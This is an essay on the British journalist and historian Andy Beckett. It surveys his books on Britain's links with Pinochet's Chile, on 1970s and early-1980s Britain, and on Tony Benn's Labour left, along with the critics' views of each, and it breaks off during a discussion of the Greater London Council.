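# Andy Beckett: Guardian journalist and historian of modern British politics

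## Early career and Pinochet in Piccadilly (2002)

Andy Beckett (born 1969) is a British journalist and historian who writes a column for the Guardian and has published four books of political history. *Pinochet in Piccadilly* (2002) is about Britain's ties to Chile, while *When the Lights Went Out* (2009), *Promised You a Miracle* (2015) and *The Searchers* (2024) are about Britain. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote two widely circulated Guardian articles, one on accelerationism, a set of ideas favouring faster technological and capitalist change, and one on the prospect of a world without jobs.

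Beckett read modern history at Balliol College, Oxford. In May 2026 he told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that he had avoided writing for it because it belonged to the student establishment. He wrote instead for The Word, a paper that students at Magdalen College set up in 1990 with early Apple computers. He edited it for a time and wrote mostly about music and film. Many of his contemporaries hoped to go straight to the Guardian, so to set himself apart he took a master's degree in journalism at Berkeley, California.

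Beckett has worked professionally since 1993, and much of his early writing was about pop. The earliest article in Rock's Backpages' *Andy Beckett*, an archive of music writing, is a profile of the critic Greil Marcus for the Independent in May 1993. Others include profiles of Jarvis Cocker and George Michael for the Independent and the Independent on Sunday in 1996. According to the podcast site Podularity (2009), he had been a feature writer at the Guardian for twelve years by 2009, so he joined in about 1997. He has since become a columnist there. He has also written for the Economist and the New York Times magazine, according to the author note in Penguin's *Andy Beckett*, and for the London Review of Books (LRB) since at least 1999. His 2025 LRB essays, listed in London Review of Books' *Andy Beckett*, were about the activist Tariq Ali, Chile and the Labour politician Tony Benn.

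The Guardian's Long Read, which began in 2014, is a series of long reported essays that the paper also issues as audio. The editor David Wolf said in Nieman Storyboard's *At the Guardian’s Long Read, no rigid formula or geographic limits* that the series runs three pieces a week of 4,000 to 6,000 words each, with a particular preference for stories about ideas, and that Guardian staff write about a third of them. In a later Nieman Storyboard interview, *A longform editor on immersive storytelling and its role in journalism*, he said writers should assume an intelligent reader who knows nothing about the subject.

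Thatcherism and the Labour left come up throughout Beckett's work. Thatcherism is the programme of freer markets, weaker trade unions, privatisation and a strong state that Margaret Thatcher's governments pursued from 1979 to 1990. The Labour left is the socialist wing of Britain's Labour Party, led by Tony Benn from the 1970s and later by Jeremy Corbyn. Both feature in Beckett's first book, *Pinochet in Piccadilly*, although most of its readers probably picked it up to read about Pinochet.

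### From the arrest to the book

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, a Marxist elected president in 1970. British-built Hawker Hunter jets fired rockets into La Moneda, the presidential palace in Santiago, and Allende died inside. General Augusto Pinochet led the dictatorship that followed, which lasted until 1990 and killed or tortured thousands of people. On 16 October 1998, when Pinochet was in London for a back operation, the British authorities arrested him at the request of a Spanish magistrate, Baltasar Garzón. He spent 16 months in detention, mostly in a villa on the Wentworth estate in Surrey, while lawyers fought over his extradition to Spain. In March 2000 the home secretary, Jack Straw, let him go home on grounds of ill health.

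Beckett covered the arrest as a reporter, and the book, according to the bookseller Casa del Libro, grew out of what he learned while doing so. He first went to Chile while Pinochet was still in custody. In an LRB diary of January 2001, he described sitting on a hill in central Santiago with an anti-Pinochet polemic hidden inside his guidebook. He felt rather foolish about the precaution. By his reckoning, about a third of the country still supported the general, but he could not tell which passers-by did. He also noticed that foreigners treated the Chile of the 1970s as a symbol, either of the destruction of a brave left-wing experiment or of the necessary removal of Soviet influence from a strategic country, while Chileans remembered something more concrete.

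The book is about the British version of that argument. Five Books' *Books by Andy Beckett* describes it as "a compound of history, investigation and travelogue", and it brought Beckett a nomination for the Sunday Times' Young Writer of the Year. Gould's (2002) Spectator review, *Not getting to know the general*, picked out interviewees on both sides, including Lord Lamont and the economist Alan Walters, who supported Pinochet, and Dick Barbour-Might, whom the junta had briefly imprisoned in Santiago's National Stadium after the coup. Beckett never met Pinochet, and reached the Surrey villa only after the general had left.

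Beckett argued that Britain and Chile had "acted as each other's political subconscious" (quoted in Maryann Bird's review for Time, 2002). His account starts early in the 19th century with Thomas Cochrane, the Scottish admiral who helped Chile win independence from Spain. British merchants then settled in the port of Valparaíso, and by the 1870s British entrepreneurs were running nitrate fields in the northern desert with labour close to slavery. Beckett gave particular attention to one of them, John Thomas North, the "Nitrate King". He thought North's career anticipated two sides of late 20th-century capitalism: the multinational company that turns a poor country into its virtual colony, and the speculator who makes paper profits from insider trading and front companies. On this account, Britain gave Chile its first harsh experience of international capitalism, and a century later Pinochet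 exported a refined version to Britain.

That pattern is suggestive but does not establish a mechanism. The case for the thesis rests on the 1970s, for which Beckett could show that particular British people acted because of Chile.

### The engines at East Kilbride

Chile was above all a cause for the Labour movement. Christopher Hitchens, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in July 2002, remembered British Labour politics of the mid-to-late 1970s as dull and full of compromises, and thought the Chile Solidarity Campaign had enlivened it. Beckett's main example was a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, outside Glasgow, which repaired aircraft engines for airlines and air forces. Workers there refused to handle engines from Chilean Hawker Hunters, the type of jet that had attacked La Moneda. Beckett visited Scotland, interviewed two of the workers and drew on the minutes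 of their union meetings.

Ann Jones's *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* (2014) uses the shop stewards' own papers to describe a boycott that began in two stages. On 14 September 1973, three days after the coup, the stewards held a routine early meeting in the factory canteen. Towards the end, Bob Somerville, a Communist, moved a resolution against the military takeover. A delegate with openly right-wing views seconded it, which helped win over the whole workforce. Nobody at the meeting yet knew of any Chilean engines in the building.

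The second stage came in March 1974. In interviews that The Herald published in 2018, the workers recalled that Bob Fulton, an inspector, picked up the card for his next job and saw that the engine belonged to the Chilean air force. Fulton, a churchgoer who had landed in Italy with the Eighth Army, refused the work as a Christian. His colleague Stuart Barr, whose reasons were political, wrote "black" in felt-tip pen on the main components. In union language, "blacking" goods meant refusing to handle them, and the fitters left the parts alone. The factory held eight Chilean engines, though the workers knew of only four.

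The engine's design made the refusal effective. Jones explains that mechanics had to strip the Avon 207 completely rather than take it apart in sections. Inspectors then checked every piece against a card, so no engine could get through the process without the consent of many people. The managers kept asking the stewards to relent and warned that a lawsuit over the contract could cost jobs, but they docked no pay, and Somerville thought some of them privately agreed with the men.

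The boycott also caused trouble for the government and union leaders. Labour had just returned to power, and in March 1974 it resolved to sign no new arms contracts with Chile but to honour the existing ones, which were worth about £50 million and included two frigates and two submarines. Ministers worried about the legality of cancelling and about copper imports, 30 per cent of which came from Chile. More than 100 Labour MPs signed a motion against delivering the ships. The engineering union was also cautious. In April its engineering section opposed the delivery of warships and submarines in a motion that did not mention aircraft. In May, with the Rolls-Royce men's boycott already under way, the union's executive extended the ban to aircraft and wrote to its 2,700 branches. Jones concludes that the factory's workers forced the union's leaders to act.

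The workers eventually agreed to lash the engines together and move them outside, where they rusted from 1975 to 1978. Lorries then took them away one night under police escort. Accounts of the boycott's length differ because they start from different dates. Hitchens's figure of almost five years fits if the boycott began with the canteen resolution, and the Herald's four years runs from Fulton's refusal. Bird was wrong to write that the men had turned the engines away within days of the coup.

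The contract was worth only £70,000 a year to Rolls-Royce. When Beckett wrote, it was hard to know how much the boycott had hurt Pinochet. Felipe Bustos Sierra's documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018) offers better evidence. In it, a Chilean air force general admits that the boycott left the regime for a time with no planes that could fly. This is one man's recollection, but he had no obvious motive to exaggerate what the Scottish trade unionists achieved.

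### Thatcher's circle and talk of a British coup

The British right took the opposite lesson from Chile. Beckett traced the connection through individuals, above all Walters, who became Thatcher's economic adviser, and Robert Moss, a journalist in her circle. Milton Friedman of the University of Chicago was a guru to Walters, and he and his colleagues advised the Pinochet regime. They advocated monetarism, the doctrine that a government should control inflation by restraining the growth of the money supply. In practice, it came with cuts in public spending and a greater reliance on markets. Chile adopted it under Pinochet and Britain under Thatcher. Beckett stressed its effects on trade unions and the poor, whose interests British politicians had taken increasingly seriously since the Second World War.

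Hitchens thought this programme was obviously paradoxical, because imposing a free market might take a very strong state. He recalled a 1976 essay by Orlando Letelier, a former colleague of Allende, who had argued that Chile's economic "shock treatment" and its torture belonged together. Agents of the dictatorship killed Letelier with a car bomb in Washington a few months later.

It is unclear how much Thatcher's circle learned from Chile. Both governments could have taken their ideas separately from Chicago, in which case Chile helped promote the policy but wasn't its source. Chile went first, though, so British monetarists had a working example to look at. The Independent's reviewer felt in *Pinochet in Piccadilly by Andy Beckett* that the argument about Pinochet's economic influence on Thatcher "rehashes familiar ground", and Bird called it no more than arguably true.

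Beckett had fresher material on soldiers, including a chapter on General Sir Walter Walker and the shadowy organisation associated with him in the 1970s, first called Unison and then Civil Assistance. The organisation lost its purpose once Thatcher took office. The Independent's reviewer found it disquieting that some people in Britain had been open to a coup like Pinochet's.

Another chapter covers the Falklands War of 1982, when Chile secretly gave British special forces a base on Dawson Island, in the Magellan Straits, for operations in Argentina. Thatcher was grateful, and her defenders have often cited this gratitude to explain her loyalty to Pinochet. Hitchens credited Beckett with refuting this explanation almost in passing. Hitchens added that any Chilean government, even Allende's, would have sided with Britain, because Chile had a long border dispute with Argentina in the same waters.

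The people who dealt with Pinochet in 1998 belonged to the other tradition. Straw had visited Chile as a left-wing student in the 1960s. Tony Blair insisted that the extradition was purely a legal question, but thought Pinochet "unspeakable" and Allende a "hero". Britain humiliated the general and eventually sent him home as an invalid, which Beckett described as a typically Blairite compromise.

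### The reviewers' reservations

Hitchens gave the book its warmest review. He had campaigned over Chile at the time, and was astonished at how well Beckett, an infant when Allende won the presidency, had reconstructed the arguments of the period. His reservation was that Beckett "confines himself to the British scene". Hitchens argued that Allende's fall also helped to turn western European communists towards parliamentary politics. He thought it gave the idea of universal human rights a hold in eastern Europe too, because official propaganda there about a murdered president drew attention to the free elections that had put him in office.

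Bird wanted more about the United States, which played a central part in the coup but appears only briefly in the book. She also doubted the subtitle, *Britain and Chile's Hidden History*, because so much of the material came from published sources and from people willing to talk. Her objection is fair for the nitrate trade and East Kilbride, but weaker for the chapters on Walker and the Falklands, which Gould thought came closest to living up to the subtitle.

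The critics disagreed about the book's coverage of the 19th century. Bird found the tales of nitrate magnates entertaining but off the point. The Independent's reviewer counted the long background among the book's strengths because it left British readers no excuse for thinking Chile had nothing to do with them. The same reviewer noted that Beckett did not examine the psychology of Pinochet's supporters.

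Gould was the harshest. He found Beckett's portrayal of Chile lifeless compared with that of Britain, and thought the portrait of Pinochet added nothing new. He admired Beckett's ingenuity in linking distant episodes but did not think two countries were enough to support a general claim about free markets and repression, an objection that seems right. He also suggested that Beckett might be "a sprinter rather than a long-distance runner", happier writing articles than books. Beckett went on to write three more books, all about Britain.

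### Later writing on Chile

In August 2002 Theresa Heine, a reader of the London Review of Books, wrote that until Pinochet the Chilean army had the best record in Latin America of staying out of politics. Beckett replied in the issue of 22 August. He agreed that the army had a constitutional wing, and named two of its generals, René Schneider, whom right-wingers assassinated in 1970, and Carlos Prats, whose removal cleared the way for the coup. But officers had also carried out successful coups in 1924, 1927 and 1932. In 1969 soldiers had revolted in Santiago against Eduardo Frei, a president of only mildly social democratic views, and insubordination grew worse under Allende. Beckett therefore saw the events of 1973 less as an aberration backed by American money than as "the awakening of an old Chilean Army instinct". Hitchens, in the review that started the correspondence, had put far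 more weight on Nixon and Kissinger. Beckett did not address Bird's complaint about the missing Americans, but his letter suggests that he had a reason for giving them little space.

On 8 September 2003, just before the coup's thirtieth anniversary, the Guardian published Beckett's article "Santiago dreaming", about Cybersyn, the Allende government's computer network for managing industry. Wright posted the article's headline and summary to a university mailing list the same day (*Stafford Beer*, 2003). Allende had brought Chile's main industries under state control, and the government soon struggled to run them, as The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn* explains. In July 1971 the government wrote to ask for help from Stafford Beer, a British expert in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisations.

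Beer's system worked from the factory floor upwards. An engineer visited a plant and, with the operators' help, drew a flowchart of production that showed the bottlenecks. The plant then recorded a few figures every day, such as raw materials used, output and absentees. A typist sent them by telex to Santiago, where a mainframe computer checked them and forecast where they were heading. If a figure fell outside its normal range, the software alerted the people nearest the problem. The alert went up a level only if they failed to fix it within a set time, first from the firm to its branch of industry, then to the sector and finally to the whole economy. Beer's team also built a futuristic operations room, with seven swivel chairs and wall screens that officials controlled with buttons in the armrests.

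Beckett reported that the designers meant to link voters, workplaces and government, and to make relations between them more equal. He called the project "a sort of socialist internet, decades ahead of its time". The phrase describes the ambition better than the system itself, since engineers modelled only about twenty factories in full and only the telex network was in regular use. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to keep supplies moving with about 200 lorries. After the coup, Beckett wrote, the military found the network intact and called in one of its managers, Raúl Espejo, to explain it. The officers disliked its egalitarian features and destroyed it. Beckett was therefore writing about technology and radical politics well before he wrote about accelerationism.

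Beckett returned to Pinochet in the London Review of Books of 10 July 2025, in an essay on the barrister Philippe Sands's book *38 Londres Street*. Sands sets Pinochet's escape from justice beside that of Walther Rauff, an SS officer central to the Nazis' use of vans to gas some 97,000 people. Rauff later managed a crab cannery in the far south of Chile. Beckett admired the interviews, including one in which Straw says he wishes he had declared Pinochet fit to travel and left the rest to the Spanish courts. He was less sure about the book's treatment of Rauff. Sands had not established when Rauff began working for Pinochet's secret police or exactly what he did for them, and Beckett thought the fascination with fugitive Nazis could draw attention away from Chile's own divisions and traditions of political violence.

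Beckett also noted that Sands leaves out the enthusiasm for the regime among conservatives in democratic countries, which Beckett considered in some ways more disturbing than its dealings with old Nazis. His example was Peregrine Worsthorne, who toured the prison camp on Dawson Island for the Sunday Telegraph in March 1974 and found conditions there "hard but not harsh". British special forces used the same island eight years later. In *Pinochet and the Nazis*, an LRB podcast released the same month as the review, Beckett and Jones (2025) discussed whether something like Pinochet's coup could have happened in Britain.

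## Two histories of Britain from 1970 to 1982

Beckett's next two books are about how Britain came to elect Margaret Thatcher and what the country became afterwards. *When the Lights Went Out* (2009) runs from Edward Heath's surprise win for the Conservatives in June 1970 to Thatcher's first victory in May 1979. *Promised You a Miracle* (2015) covers 1980 to 1982. They are best read as one argument. Beckett thinks Britain had real problems in the 1970s but more than one way to solve them, and that many of the changes people credit to Thatcher, or blame on her, started before she had the power to make them.

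### The 1970s as a warning

Beckett grew up hearing that nobody should want to go back to the seventies. In the usual account, overmighty unions and feeble governments ran the country down until the "Winter of Discontent" of 1978–79, when public-sector workers struck over pay and the dead went unburied. Thatcher, in this account, then rescued the country. Ian Jack, who reviewed Beckett's 2009 book for the London Review of Books, noted that David Cameron had repeated this story in 2006 and thought Gordon Brown could just as easily have done so.

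The historians Black and Pemberton explained in 2009 why the story of decline lasted. The slump shocked people after 25 years of growth, newspapers presented Britain's troubles as unique, and social scientists mostly took decline for granted. Thatcher later used the story against the unions, and Tony Blair used it against the old Labour Party. Strikes were worse in Italy and the United States, though they were supposedly the British disease.

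Beckett argued, without denying the strikes or the inflation, that British politics in the 1970s "was about moments of possibility as well as periods of entropy". Conflicts of interest were out in the open, and many people cared more about feminism, environmentalism or gay rights than about the main parties. He went to Highbury Fields in London, where a plaque commemorates a torchlight rally in 1970 by 150 members of the Gay Liberation Front. Progressive Britain's review *When the lights went out* quotes him as writing that, for people in these movements, the decade was "a maze of possibilities". The old left and the new did not always get on. In October 1971 the National Women's Liberation Conference and the miners' union met in Skegness at the same time, and the feminists disrupted the miners' evening of striptease.

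Some of the figures support Beckett's account. Union membership rose from 43 per cent of the workforce in 1968 to 54 per cent in 1978, and had halved by 2008. The number of shop stewards quadrupled as power moved down to the shop floor. Millions of workers evidently thought a union worth joining, though Black and Pemberton point out that the unions became less popular with the public as they grew.

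Labour's defeat in 1979 was also less severe than people remember. The party won 75,000 more votes than it had in October 1974, and the Conservatives owed their majority of 43 mainly to people who had previously voted for the Liberals, the nationalists or the National Front. This is good evidence that Labour's voters did not desert it en masse. But turnout rose, so Labour's share of the vote fell by about two percentage points.

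### Interviews and site visits

Beckett began his research for the book in 2003. According to the Orwell Foundation's website, it is written for the general reader and modelled on American New Journalism, which uses the techniques of fiction in reporting. As in *Pinochet in Piccadilly*, he looked for the people involved and visited the places. He called the book the story of "my search" for the truth about an era, and preferred to examine single events closely instead of listing everything that happened.

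The method worked best where the written record was thin. Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister who returned to office in 1974, often had his driver take him to the north London house of his doctor, Joe Stone, where he stayed talking for an hour or two. Stone wrote little about Wilson's health. His son Richard, who later became Wilson's doctor, told Beckett that Wilson had lost his former mastery of detail, that heavy drinking had dulled his mind, and that he knew he was in decline. Denis Healey, Wilson's chancellor, told Beckett that Wilson had been a terrible prime minister. The journalist Geoffrey Goodman, who had worked with Wilson, objected in a letter to the London Review of Books that Wilson drank very little until his final years, when his health was already failing.

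Healey was more guarded about his own record. In 1976, with the pound collapsing, he had to ask the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the largest loan it had ever made. The Treasury had given him inflated figures for public borrowing, which strengthened the case for spending cuts. In an exchange Ramsay quotes from the book, Beckett asked Healey whether officials had duped him. Healey said it was less a conspiracy than an attempt to get the policies they believed in. Beckett thought this a fine distinction and noticed that Healey promptly changed the subject.

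Beckett reconstructed the most famous picket of the decade, at Saltley in Birmingham. During the miners' strike of 1972, pickets tried to stop lorries from collecting coke at a depot there. On 10 February some 20,000 trade unionists, most of them from local factories, filled all five roads to the site. A retired policeman, one of about 800 on duty, told Beckett how the plan to block a viaduct failed when the crowd came over the hill. *The 1970s, mainly viewed from the top* (Gorton) quotes the interview. The police had no riot shields and relied on pushing, and officers would have been in serious trouble for using truncheons. The depot closed its gates, and an official inquiry later awarded the miners a 20 per cent pay rise. Thatcher, then in Heath's cabinet, wrote in her memoirs that Saltley mattered as much to her as it did to the left.

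Beckett also met Philip Bellingham, who had worked next door to the depot. Bellingham remembered that someone had painted "The miners will win" on a wall, and that the words were still there after the miners' defeat in 1985. In *When the Lights Went Out, By Andy Beckett*, Vinen (2009) thought such interviews often revealed more than thousands of pages of government documents.

Others were less impressed. Jack felt that Beckett sometimes went on too long about his journeys, including the weather, the transport and the magazines he bought at the station. The Independent's other review, *When the Lights Went Out*, found that the meeting with Heath added little. Thatcher's former adviser Alfred Sherman wore boxer shorts to meet Beckett and put her rise down to chance. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books, an American conservative journal, liked the trains and buses and thought they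 made the story fresh and often funny. Gorton, writing for the Socialist Party, wanted fewer prime ministers and more ordinary people. That complaint has some force, since the book questions an elite's view of the decade but still gives that elite a great deal of room.

### The three-day week

The book takes its title from the winter of 1973–74, which is also the best test of its argument. Two energy shortages coincided. Oil producers cut supplies to countries they thought had backed Israel in the October war, and prices soared. In November, after coal managers had rejected their pay claim, the miners banned overtime, and power stations began to run short of coal.

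Heath rationed electricity early because of what had happened during the 1972 strike. The electricity board had warned then that it might have to black out large areas indiscriminately, including hospitals, and the cabinet had met by candlelight before giving in (Tinline, 2022). On 13 December 1973 Heath announced emergency measures on television, and from 31 December most industrial and commercial users could have electricity on only three days a week.

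Television also had to close down at 10.30 p.m., the speed limit fell to 50 miles an hour and offices turned down their heating. After Patrick Jenkin, the energy minister, advised people to brush their teeth in the dark, newspapers printed photographs of his own house with the lights on. Hawkins (2020) writes in *The gravest economic crisis since the end of the war* that one factory restarted a waterwheel last used in 1737.

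The winter was mild and people coped. They spent more time with their children and in their gardens, and golf courses and fishing-tackle shops did well. The Herald recalled a Glasgow candle-maker who reportedly earned more in three weeks than in the previous three years, and a seaman who told a newspaper poll he would like a permanent three-day week on full pay. Beckett called the three-day week "a sort of extended national holiday". But average earnings fell by 4½ per cent between December and January, and more than a million people applied for unemployment benefit, which workers could claim for two days a week.

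Output fell far less than anyone had expected. In March 1974 Tony Benn, the new industry secretary, estimated in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, that manufacturing output might have fallen by up to a fifth over the quarter. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1974) soon estimated that industrial production had fallen by a little over 6 per cent and the whole economy's output by about 3½ per cent. About half of the industrial index measured deliveries, which included goods that firms already had in stock, so the Bank thought the true industrial fall might be 8 per cent. Hawkins reports that economists now put the drop in gross domestic product (GDP) at 2.7 per cent.

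Jack wrote that output per hour rose. The government had no official productivity figures, but a minister told the Commons on 19 March that many firms were said to have reached about 80 per cent of normal output (Hansard 1974). A firm that did so in 60 per cent of its usual days was producing a third more per day. Some of that increase probably came from longer shifts and from using up parts already in stock, so it is weak evidence that a shorter week would have worked permanently.

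The recovery was disappointing. GDP did not regain its mid-1973 level until the end of 1976. According to a Treasury minister's answer in Hansard (1977), industry produced less from April 1975 to September 1976 than it had in February 1974, in the middle of the three-day week. Beckett was therefore right that the emergency was milder than legend suggests. But the same figures make the years after it look worse, which does not help his case for the decade as a whole.

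The miners moved from an overtime ban to a full strike in February, and Heath called an election on the question of who governed Britain. He lost power to Wilson, who formed a minority government, and the miners got most of the 31 per cent rise they wanted.

### Who believed in decline

Declinism, the belief that Britain was in lasting economic and political decline, predated the 1970s and had some basis in fact. Between 1950 and 1970 Britain's share of world manufactured exports fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. Beckett argued that in the mid-1970s the belief spread through books, newspapers, television and pop music, and became apocalyptic. He quoted a senior civil servant who, when a colleague asked in 1975 how he was, said he was waiting for the collapse like everyone else.

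In *Revolution in the head*, a 2015 interview with Prospect, Beckett said that the gloomy story of the seventies "reflects a crisis of the elite". Wealthy people paid high taxes and felt their world closing in, while many working-class and middle-class families had rising incomes, especially late in the decade, and were thinking about buying a bigger car or a home of their own. Beckett accepted that foreign competition was a real threat and that Keynesian economics, which relied on government spending to maintain employment, was becoming less effective. But he objected that declinists drew too much of their evidence from people at the top.

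This was clearer than the book. In 2009 Vinen made the same distinction between elites and everyone else, and wondered whether Beckett's attention to the decade's complexities had obscured it. Jack thought "crisis" was too noisy a word, because he remembered something more like the hush that comes with fog.

Other reviewers doubted that the book changed the picture much. The Irish Times' *On a decade of near-anarchy in the UK* praised it highly but found that most of its chapters reinforced the popular impression of incompetence and decline. Hensher (2009), in *Back to the future?*, thought the chapter on the IMF loan showed how far revisionism could go before the facts contradicted it. One of Beckett's best facts is that income inequality reached its lowest point in 1977, but Hensher replied that very high income tax may have been one cause. That is true, but a government that taxes the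 rich to reduce inequality has not failed by its own standards. The former Labour MP Bryan Gould, in *A Tale of Two Decades*, enjoyed the reportage but found surprisingly little analysis.

The Claremont Review's main regret was Beckett's treatment of the origins of Thatcher's support. Beckett devoted his longest chapter to the National Association for Freedom, a right-wing group that helped break the strike at Grunwick, a photographic processing firm in London. He left out the other middle-class groups that formed around 1974, above all the Federation of Small Businesses, which later recruited 250,000 members. This is a serious gap in a book about how Thatcher came to power, because angry shopkeepers and small employers resembled her voters more than a handful of activists with military backgrounds did.

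Beckett was stronger on the policies Thatcher inherited. James Callaghan, who succeeded Wilson in 1976, told that year's Labour conference that Britain could no longer spend its way out of recession, and Milton Friedman admired the speech. Gavyn Davies, a young adviser in Downing Street, wanted Labour to sell council houses to their tenants. Beckett told Prospect that Davies was aghast when Callaghan refused, and equally aghast when Thatcher sold them in her own way.

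### The revolution in the head

In an afterword to *When the Lights Went Out*, Beckett suggested that the "long seventies" lasted until Thatcher's second term, which began in 1983. *Promised You a Miracle* seems to contradict this, because it describes a new Britain that had already emerged by the end of 1982. He explained in *Prospect* that different parts of society change at different speeds. Pop music had entered the new era by 1979 or 1980, while the unions had barely done so by 1983.

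Beckett called the change "a revolution in the head", a haphazard but lasting shift in how people thought. Thatcher's government was failing for much of this period. Official unemployment rose from 1.3 million when she took office to more than 3 million in 1982, riots broke out in several cities in 1981, and early that year she backed down when the miners threatened to strike. Beckett argues that her ideas took hold even while most people disliked her, often among people who had no intention of helping her.

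His cases come from well outside Westminster:

- **British Leyland.** The state-owned carmaker had 234 strikes or shorter stoppages in 1979 and 126 in the first half of 1980, figures that Paddy Kehoe of RTÉ took from the Penguin paperback. It then launched a successful small car, the Metro, as "a British Car to Beat the World". Patriotic marketing of this kind came well before the Falklands War.
- **London's Docklands.** A development corporation set about turning derelict docks into what became a district of glass towers and investment banks, and displaced many local people. Jason Cowley of the New Statesman noted how neatly the setting served Beckett, because the four politicians who left Labour to found the Social Democratic Party announced their departure from David Owen's house in the same area.
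- **Independent television producers.** Channel 4 bought its programmes from small outside companies. Beckett followed one whose founders began on the left and ended up briefing Thatcher. He called such people "Secret Thatcherites".
- **The Greater London Council.** Ken Livingstone, later a subject of *The Searchers*, took control in May 1981 and promoted feminism, anti-racism and gay equality. Thatcher abolished the council, but the causes survived.

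The television producers are the most persuasive example, because Beckett could show how their views changed as they ran a business. The council doesn't fit a simple story about Thatcherism, but it belongs in the book because Beckett was describing a release of energy in which Thatcher's opponents also took part. He was also interested in what those opponents missed. Livingstone's economic advisers thought hard about London's future but never visited the City, its financial district.

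The reviewers focus on the book's cars, buildings, pop and television. None of them discusses computers or other new technology, although cheap home computers went on sale in Britain in these years.

### Whether three years are enough

John Campbell, who reviewed *Promised You A Miracle* for The Independent, accepted Beckett's thesis. He thought Beckett had shown brilliantly how much was starting in 1981 that owed nothing to the government or opposed it. Campbell believed that year's royal wedding, improbable cricket victory over Australia and film *Chariots of Fire* also helped to restore national confidence before the Falklands War.

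Two academics at the University of Sheffield had doubts. The criminologist Stephen Farrall, in *A review of Andy Beckett's 'Promised You a Miracle'*, thought that covering such a short period made processes look like events. Crime began to rise in the early 1960s, soared in the 1980s and peaked in 1994, yet in the book it appears mostly as rioting. Mortgage repossessions doubled from 3,480 in 1980 to 6,900 in 1982, but had reached 75,000 by 1991, so an account that stops in 1982 misses most of the damage. Farrall would have started the story of Thatcherism in 1945, when the Conservatives lost power and began to accommodate themselves to the post-war consensus.

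In *This is Britain 80-82*, Dommett (2016) asked why Beckett had chosen these years and these examples. She found the general argument persuasive but the story a little too neat. She wanted to know whether Thatcher's ideas appealed more in some industries than in others, and whether people already held them firmly in 1982. She thought the new ideas may have emerged in those three years but took decades to transform the country.

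Beckett had partly anticipated this. He told Prospect that the new world came into view between 1980 and 1982, and that the rest of the decade was "more about the sketch being filled in". He did not claim that everything in modern Britain dated from those years. The City was deregulated in 1986, and its currency trading had already grown in the 1970s. Penguin, his publisher, was less careful and gave *Promised You A Miracle* the subtitle *Why 1980-82 Made Modern Britain*.

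Beckett found people whose lives and opinions changed within three years, and their stories make a good case that the new attitudes were already forming. They cannot support his publisher's claim about mass consciousness, which needs evidence about the wider population, such as surveys over a longer period. Producers, designers and pop singers are an unusual sample. The Tablet's *Promised You A Miracle* (2015) illustrates the difficulty of generalising. Its reviewer, who came from a family of Irish origin and regarded the end of empire as an achievement, did not recognise the pervasive sense of decline from which Beckett's Britain was supposed to be recovering.

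Beckett considered the Falklands War pivotal, and John Hoskyns, who had run Thatcher's policy unit, told him that without it the next election might have produced a hung parliament. So the change in attitudes alone might not have kept her in office. Beckett replied that a Labour government elected in 1983 would still have had to come to terms with a more individualist, consumerist country. He admitted that this was speculation, but it fits what he had found about the 1970s, when Davies was already trying to persuade a Labour prime minister to sell council houses.

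## The Searchers (2024) and Beckett's writing on Labour since

In the 1970s Tony Benn, like Thatcher, thought people wanted more control over their own lives. He believed Labour could offer it through democracy in workplaces, local government and the party itself. Beckett's *The Searchers* (2024) follows Benn and four younger allies from the student revolts of 1968 to Jeremy Corbyn's leadership of the party and its aftermath.

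Benn entered Parliament in 1950, gave up a peerage to stay in the House of Commons and served as a minister under Harold Wilson and James Callaghan. Ken Livingstone led the Greater London Council (GLC) from 1981 to 1986 and was mayor of London from 2000 to 2008. John McDonnell ran the GLC's finances and later became Corbyn's shadow chancellor. Diane Abbott became Britain's first black woman MP in 1987. Corbyn, an MP since 1983, led Labour from 2015 to 2020.

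Benn died in 2014, but the other four all spoke to Beckett, according to Jacobin's *The Rise and Fall of Labour's Radical Generation*. Binette (2024), in *The Searchers by Andy Beckett*, found these interviews sometimes illuminating but noted that the book has no footnotes, which makes its claims harder to check. After the 2017 election, Beckett asked McDonnell whether he still wanted to overthrow capitalism, as his Who's Who entry said, or to save it through reform. McDonnell smiled and, without ruling out either, said he wanted "a staged transformation of our economic system".

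The five usually won their own seats, but they lost most of their battles inside the party, and Labour lost the general elections of 1983, 2017 and 2019 on programmes close to theirs. Beckett argues that their project was, in his publisher's words, "much more influential than electoral history might suggest". He thinks they changed what people in Britain accept, above all on race, sexuality and the running of cities.

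### Benn before and after 1968

Benn began as a moderniser. He was minister of technology from 1966 to 1970, when Wilson's government hoped to revive the economy through science and state-led industry, a programme known as "White Heat" after a speech Wilson gave in 1963. In *London Calling*, Vinen places the early Benn in a modernising current that ran through all the parties, and recalls that many Conservatives sympathised with his campaign to renounce his title. In Vinen's view, the protests of 1968 gave Benn, then 43, a midlife crisis. Steer (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Labour's New Left* that Benn visited a student occupation in Bristol incognito.

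Benn's break with his past was less complete than it looked. After becoming industry secretary in 1974, he encouraged shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace to draw up their own plan for the company, which intended to cut a third of its workforce. They proposed making heat pumps, solar panels and artificial limbs. Benn's Alternative Economic Strategy went much further, combining higher public spending with price and import controls, public ownership of one large company in each major sector, and withdrawal from the European Economic Community.

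Florence Sutcliffe-Braithwaite, who reviewed *The Searchers* for the London Review of Books in November 2024, cited the historian David Edgerton's view that this strategy complemented "White Heat". Stuart Holland, the economist behind it, soon decided that it relied too much on the state. Benn still believed in planning and technology and had come to support workers' control as well, but it is hard to reconcile shop stewards' plans for their own factories with a national plan written by ministers.

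Benn never found out whether the two could work together. Wilson and senior civil servants obstructed him, and in 1981 he lost the contest for Labour's deputy leadership to Denis Healey by less than one percentage point, despite winning four-fifths of the vote among party members. According to Steer, Beckett shows that Benn could have won if Corbyn had lobbied the public sector union NUPE more effectively.

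### The Greater London Council

The GLC is the best test of Beckett's thesis, because the group held power there and had money to spend. Labour won the council elections in May 1981 under a leader from the party's right. Livingstone, who had enough support among the new councillors, replaced him in an afternoon and gave all the important posts to the left.

McDonnell, as chair of finance, combed through legislation for ways to raise money. He found one in the "Miscellaneous" section of Edward Heath's Local Government Act of 1972, which let councils add 2p to the rates, a local property tax, for any new activity they thought beneficial. The GLC's budget grew from £1 billion to £3 billion during his time in charge.

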